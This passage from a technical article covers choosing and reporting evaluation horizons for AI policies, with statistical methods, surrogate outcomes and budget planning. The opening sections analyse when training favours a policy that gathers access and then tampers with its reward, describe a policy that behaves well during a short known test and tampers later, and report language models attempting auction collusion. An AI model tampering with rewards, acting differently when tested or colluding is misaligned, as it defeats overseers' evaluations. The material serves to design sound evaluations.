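If training uses 50-step episodes and ignores everything after them, collecting access only loses points, so training favours the policy that just works. With episodes of 51 steps or more, training favours tampering. If training instead discounts rewards over an endless run, tampering is best when

$$30\gamma^{50} > 0.2\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{49}),$$

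which holds for $\gamma$ above about 0.963. A discount factor of 0.95 removes the incentive and one of 0.99 does not.

Shortening the test has no such effect, because it does not change what the policy has learned. The next table assumes that training finds the best policy for the training horizon, that the policy keeps behaving the same way after that horizon, and that the policy cannot tell how long the test will last.

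| Training | 50-step test shows | 200-step test shows |
|---|---|---|
| 50-step episodes | Only work | Only work |
| 200-step episodes | Collecting access | Collecting access, then tampering |

If the policy knows the test will last 50 steps, it may not collect access at all, because the access would not pay off in time. During the test, it would then look the same as the policy that only works, but it might tamper in a longer deployment.

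The training horizon can be longer than the episode. With partial-episode bootstrapping, training still counts the estimated value of rewards after the cut-off, which can preserve the incentive to prepare a hack.

Removing the incentive does not guarantee that the behaviour disappears, either. A short-sighted policy can carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the first step is rewarded on its own. A language model may also have learned goals elsewhere in its training that lead it to plan ahead regardless of the current rewards. Nor does a longer look-ahead always bring a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which looking one step ahead leads to a return of 91 and looking two steps ahead leads to −91.

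Conversely, a policy with a long training horizon may fail to find a hack that would increase its reward. Farquhar and colleagues had two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting that ordinary training over the whole series would teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried to collude, in some cases by using a first bid of 0.01 or 0.0001 to signal how much they could afford. Their rewards rose when they colluded, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training set-up, which had to update several models over much longer episodes than in the other tasks.

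## Choosing, testing and reporting an evaluation horizon

No single test length would have suited all the policies described so far. An evaluator can still choose a length for a stated purpose and show how much the result depends on the length.

### A procedure

1. State the deployment horizon, as a range if it varies from one use to the next.
2. Measure time in the unit that will limit the policy in real use, such as hours for a customer with a deadline or dollars for one with a budget. Record the other units as well.
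3. Fix the type of score, the checkpoints and the number of runs before the test. Otherwise it is easy to pick, afterwards, the length that favours a preferred policy.
4. Score every run at many checkpoints. Publish the whole curve, with the number of runs still going at each point.
5. If the curves cross, report the crossover point with a range of uncertainty. If they do not, report the longest length tested.
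6. Run the test both with and without telling the policy when it will end.

The average length of use can be a poor choice of test length. In the first section, policy A earned 5 per step, while B earned nothing for 20 steps and then 8 per step. Suppose two thirds of uses last 10 steps and the rest last 100, which averages 40. In a 40-step test, A wins by 200 to 160. Over the actual mix of uses, B earns 213 on average and A earns 200, because B's lead over A in the long uses outweighs its shortfall in the short ones.

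An evaluator can test whether a known end changes a policy's behavior by announcing 50 steps in some runs and 500 in others, then comparing the first 50 steps. Any difference beyond chance comes from the announcement. The evaluator can stop the second group at step 50, so the test takes little compute. Letting some runs continue past the announced end would also detect a policy like the robot that dived at its time limit.

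A safety test with no failures also needs a range for the failure rate. If all 100 independent runs pass, the true failure rate for runs of that length is below 3%, with 95% confidence. The result sets no limit on failures after the last step tested.

### When noise looks like a crossover

A small test can show a crossover that does not exist. In some tasks in HORIZON, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a language model writes a plan for two simulated robot arms to move coloured cubes. The researchers varied the length of the task by combining more subtasks, not by changing the running time, but the statistical problem is the same. The table gives average success over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

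| Task length | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.3% ± 6.4 | 92.6% ± 6.4 |
| Second | 25.9% ± 6.4 | 40.7% ± 17.0 |
| Third | 11.1% ± 11.1 | 25.9% ± 23.1 |
| Longest | 3.7% ± 6.4 | 7.4% ± 6.4 |

Claude leads on the shortest tasks and trails at every longer length. The figures are consistent with nine tasks per run, which over three runs gives each model 27 attempts at each length. If so, Claude leads by 26 successes to 25 on the shortest tasks, and GPT-5 mini leads by 11 to 7 at the second length. GPT-5 mini's runs at that length had 2, 4 and 5 successes, and Claude's had 2, 2 and 3.

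If the two models were equally good at each length and all attempts were independent, they would still swap places between the first two lengths about a third of the time. About 12% of the time, they would swap places and differ by at least four successes at the second length. GPT-5 mini also leads at the third and fourth lengths, so it may really be better at long tasks. But a crossover requires both models' leads to be real, and Claude's lead at the first length depends on one attempt.

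Running totals cross by chance even more easily. If a fair coin toss decides which of two policies gains a point at each step, the lead changes between three and four times in 100 steps, on average. Averaging over more runs shrinks the gaps between the totals but doesn't stop the lead from changing.

The uncertainty of a crossover point depends on the angle at which the curves meet. As a rough rule,

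$$\text{uncertainty in time} \approx \frac{\text{uncertainty in the gap}}{\text{rate at which the gap is changing}}.$$

B gains 3 points on A per step, so a 15-point error in the gap between them moves their crossover by 5 steps. In *EdgeBench*, GLM-5.1 was gaining on GPT-5.4 by only about 0.25 points an hour at the end of the test, so a one-point error in their gap would move the projected crossover by about four hours.

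A more general method is bootstrapping. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping both policies' results for each task together, then recalculates the curves and notes where they cross. Doing this a thousand times gives a range for the crossover point. If the curves don't cross in, say, 300 of those samples, the evaluator should report that too.

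### Forecasting a long run from a short one

EdgeBench's average scores follow a curve regular enough to extrapolate. For each of its five models, the best-so-far score averaged over all 134 tasks fits

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time when it reaches half that ceiling, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises.

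*EdgeBench* offers an explanation for this shape. Let $x$ be the share of the ceiling reached so far. If the solved parts of a task help the agent solve the remaining parts, progress is fastest when there is plenty of both, and its rate is proportional to $x(1-x)$. If each further level of difficulty also multiplies the time needed by a constant factor, the natural measure of time is its logarithm. Together these assumptions give

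$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t}=\beta x(1-x),$$

and the solution is the curve above. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the good fit is only weak support for this explanation.

The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the scores up to hour 12. The typical error was below 1 point out of 100 for every model. But the scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so even a forecast of no change would have been fairly close. An error of almost 1 point is also too large to reliably rank models with close scores, such as GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which finished 1.9 points apart.

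If two fitted curves are accurate, they give the crossover point directly. Suppose $\beta = 1$ for both, and policy P has a ceiling of 50 and a midpoint of 1 hour, while Q has a ceiling of 70 and a midpoint of 3 hours. They are equal when

$$\frac{50}{1+1/t}=\frac{70}{1+3/t},\quad\text{or}\quad 50(t+3)=70(t+1),$$

which gives $t=4$ hours and a score of 40. P leads before that and Q afterwards.

The last column of the next table describes another possible curve for Q, with a ceiling of 60 and a midpoint of about 2.3 hours.

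| Hours | P | Q, ceiling 70 | Q, ceiling 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.2 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 50.9 | 46.7 |
| 12 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 50.4 |

The two versions of Q stay within 0.9 points of each other for the first two hours, so a two-hour test could easily fail to tell them apart. By hour 12 they are almost 6 points apart. The second version does not overtake P until about 5.4 hours.

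The EdgeBench paper gives three caveats about its fitted curve. The curve describes averages over many tasks, while single tasks have long plateaus and sudden jumps. It may fail if tasks contain severe bottlenecks or differ too much in how quickly agents make progress on them. The fitted ceiling applies only to the range of times tested and is not an absolute limit.

Such a fit also cannot predict a sudden late failure, because the curve can only rise, like the best-so-far scores it describes. A more flexible curve would not help if the early data contained no sign of the failure. The tampering policy in the previous section took the same first 50 steps as the policy that never misused its access, so any formula fitted to those steps gives both policies the same forecast. Averaging across tasks can hide a failure even after it happens, because a fall from 100 to 0 on one of 134 tasks lowers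 the average by only 0.75 points.

### How Google measured a slow change in its users

A deployed system can change the people who use it, and a short test may end before they have changed. Internet companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns each user to one of them at random. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests ran for two weeks or less.

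Google wanted to know whether users who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, an effect called ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that a longer A/B test was not enough, because seasonal changes and updates to other parts of the system also altered the gap between the two versions, often by more than the slow change in users' behavior did. The researchers solved this with two comparisons in which both groups see the same version.

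1. After the A/B test ends, both groups receive the same version. Any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what they saw before. The drawback is that this gives no result until the test is over, which can take months.
2. During the test, one fixed group sees version B every day. Each day, Google also draws a fresh group from users who normally see A and shows them B for that day only. Both groups see B on the same day, so the difference between them reflects the fixed group's longer experience of B.

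The second comparison let the researchers track how users changed over time. In ten tests of the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate in each test.

An invented example shows how a curve of this kind can reverse a decision. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 10% at once, but users gradually become 15% less likely to click. If this happens at an exponential rate with a time constant of 30 days, revenue on day $t$, relative to its old level, is

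$$1.10\,\big(1-0.15\,(1-e^{-t/30})\big).$$

A two-week test shows an average gain of 6.7%. Daily revenue falls below its old level after about 28 days, and total revenue falls behind after about 68. In the long run the company loses 6.5%.

In 2011, Google used its findings to change the auction that selects and orders search advertisements, giving more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking. The findings also led it to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change in users' behaviour to the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked, including the pages those advertisements led to.

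The studies identified users by browser cookies, so people who keep their cookies for a long time could have distorted the results. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they see no obvious reason why ad quality would predict such a distortion.

### Surrogate outcomes

Each of Google's studies took about three months, so the researchers built a model to predict the long-term effect from quality measures available in a short test. A short-term measure used in this way is called a surrogate outcome. A surrogate index predicts the long-term result from one or more surrogate outcomes.

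The method assumes that a change affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. The surrogates' relationship to the outcome must also be causal, and must be the same for the new change as in the data used to build the index. *PROXIMA* (2026) traces the formal conditions to work by Prentice in 1989.

If the assumptions fail, a surrogate can move in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, describe the "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps the outcome, yet the change makes the outcome worse. Clickbait, for example, raises clicks but can drive users away later. A short-term loss can also mislead, as when people on a job-training course earn less at first but more in later years.

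In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a simple surrogate index on 200 past Netflix A/B tests containing 1,098 variants. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days, and report that the predictions and the 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Agreement may have been slightly lower, since they also report that 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were not statistically significant, which implies disagreement on at least 7.5% of variants.

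The index would have selected some variants for launch, and 79% of these also passed the 63-day test, but it identified only 65% of all the variants that passed. None of the variants it selected was significantly harmful over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more short tests would make up for the missed successes, and a two-week cycle allows more than that. The calculation assumes that extra tests require few resources and that the benefits of separate changes add up.

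A 63-day average is also easier to predict than a distant outcome, because it includes the first 14 days. Some reversals take longer. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality filters for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

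The 26 experts at the workshop behind that paper mostly considered such reversals rare. They thought published accounts exaggerate how often reversals happen, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. Reversals were more common with changes involving content quality, pricing, and aggressive charging in games. The evidence that reversals are rare is limited, because companies run few long experiments and usually stop those with very large early effects.

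The workshop participants also pointed out that the error range around a surrogate's prediction is often too narrow, because it covers chance variation but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. They added that a surrogate can stop working once people optimise for it. For example, if activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could send notifications every seven days and raise activity on day 7 without raising it on day 60.

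Evaluators can partly check a short-term measure against past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared a new short-term measure with its existing one on 123 past tests before adopting the new one. The experts at the workshop agreed that validating any surrogate requires at least a few long experiments.

### Short-to-long policy evaluation

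Work on surrogates usually concerns a single intervention, such as a training course, that ends before the surrogate is measured, whereas a policy keeps acting afterward. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) presents methods for predicting a new policy's full return from its first few steps, even if it uses actions that were unavailable to earlier policies. The main method learns how early steps relate to full return from complete runs of older policies, then applies that relationship to the new policy.

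This requires two main assumptions. Rewards must depend on the state, such as a patient's health, and not directly on the action. The older runs must also include early histories like those the new policy produces.

The researchers tested the method on a simulator of HIV treatment in which a full run has 200 steps of five days each, so observing only 20 steps shortens the wait from 1,000 days to 100. At short observation lengths, the method predicted returns more accurately than the alternatives on both this simulator and a kidney dialysis simulator. Multiplying the average early reward by the length of the run sometimes worked well, but its accuracy varied widely.

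They also tried to flag bad HIV policies early. By their threshold, 5 of 50 policies were unsafe. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because a detector that never flags anything would be right 90% of the time.

A test on batteries shows that the method can fail badly when the older data are unrepresentative. The method had to predict from a battery's first five charging cycles whether it would last more than 550 cycles. When trained on 41 batteries, it was right 86.7% of the time. When trained only on the 24 that had lasted fewer than 700 cycles, it was right 26.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A second method, which fits a general model of how batteries behave and adjusts it to each new one, was right 74.6% of the time with either training set.

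*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) explains why ranking policies from shorter runs requires some assumption. Two policies can pass through the same states until the last step, when one earns 100 and the other earns nothing, so only a full-length run can tell them apart.

The assumption they use is that, once the first $h$ steps are known, the new policy and the old one have the same expected future return:

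$$E_{\text{new}}[\text{later rewards}\mid\text{first } h \text{ steps}] = E_{\text{old}}[\text{later rewards}\mid\text{first } h \text{ steps}].$$

In one example, an old drug helps 50% of patients and a new one helps 70%. The condition holds if patients who have improved after five days do equally well on either drug from then on. The standard surrogate assumption would require those patients to do equally well under every possible policy, including one that stops treatment.

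In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, 10% of a full run was enough to predict correctly whether the new policy would beat the old one. The estimates could be accurate even when the condition did not strictly hold. These results are encouraging for treatments whose early effects indicate a patient's later health. The condition fails for the tampering policy, whose future differs from the harmless policy's.

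### Spending a fixed budget

EdgeBench's main 12-hour comparison took 24,120 agent-hours and was too large to extend in full. The researchers ran 80 tasks with four models for 28 hours, and 18 tasks with two models for 72 hours.

A similar mixture suits smaller budgets. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 hours for one policy, and scores typically vary by 20 points between runs. The table gives the likely error in the average score (its standard error).

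| Plan | Runs observed at 12 hours | Standard error at 12 hours | Runs observed at 72 hours | Standard error at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 runs of 12 hours | 83 | 2.2 | 0 | – |
| 13 runs of 72 hours | 13 | 5.5 | 13 | 5.5 |
| 46 runs of 12 hours and 6 of 72 | 52 | 2.8 | 6 | 8.2 |

The mixed plan loses little precision at 12 hours and still provides some evidence about what happens later. Its six long runs have an 88% chance of revealing a late failure that affects 30% of runs, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that affects 5%. The evaluator should choose at random which runs to extend, because extending only the most promising ones would make the policy look better at 72 hours than it is.

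Checkpoints should be closer together early in a run, when scores usually change fastest. Doubling the interval each time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, covers a wide range with five measurements and places a single crossover within a factor of two. If scoring is expensive, the evaluator can save a copy of the work every 15 minutes and decide later which copies to score. A 16-hour run produces 64 copies, and a binary search can narrow the crossover to one 15-minute interval in about six rounds. The evaluator scores the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the crossover, and so on. This works only if the curves cross once and the noise is small.

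More checkpoints do not make up for too few runs, because neighbouring scores from the same run tend to be affected by the same chance factors. Checkpoints can also miss brief events, so a safety test should record every violation when it happens.

Checkpoints in one long run cannot replace separate runs if the policy has access to the run's end time. Testing at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours then takes 15 hours per repetition instead of 8.
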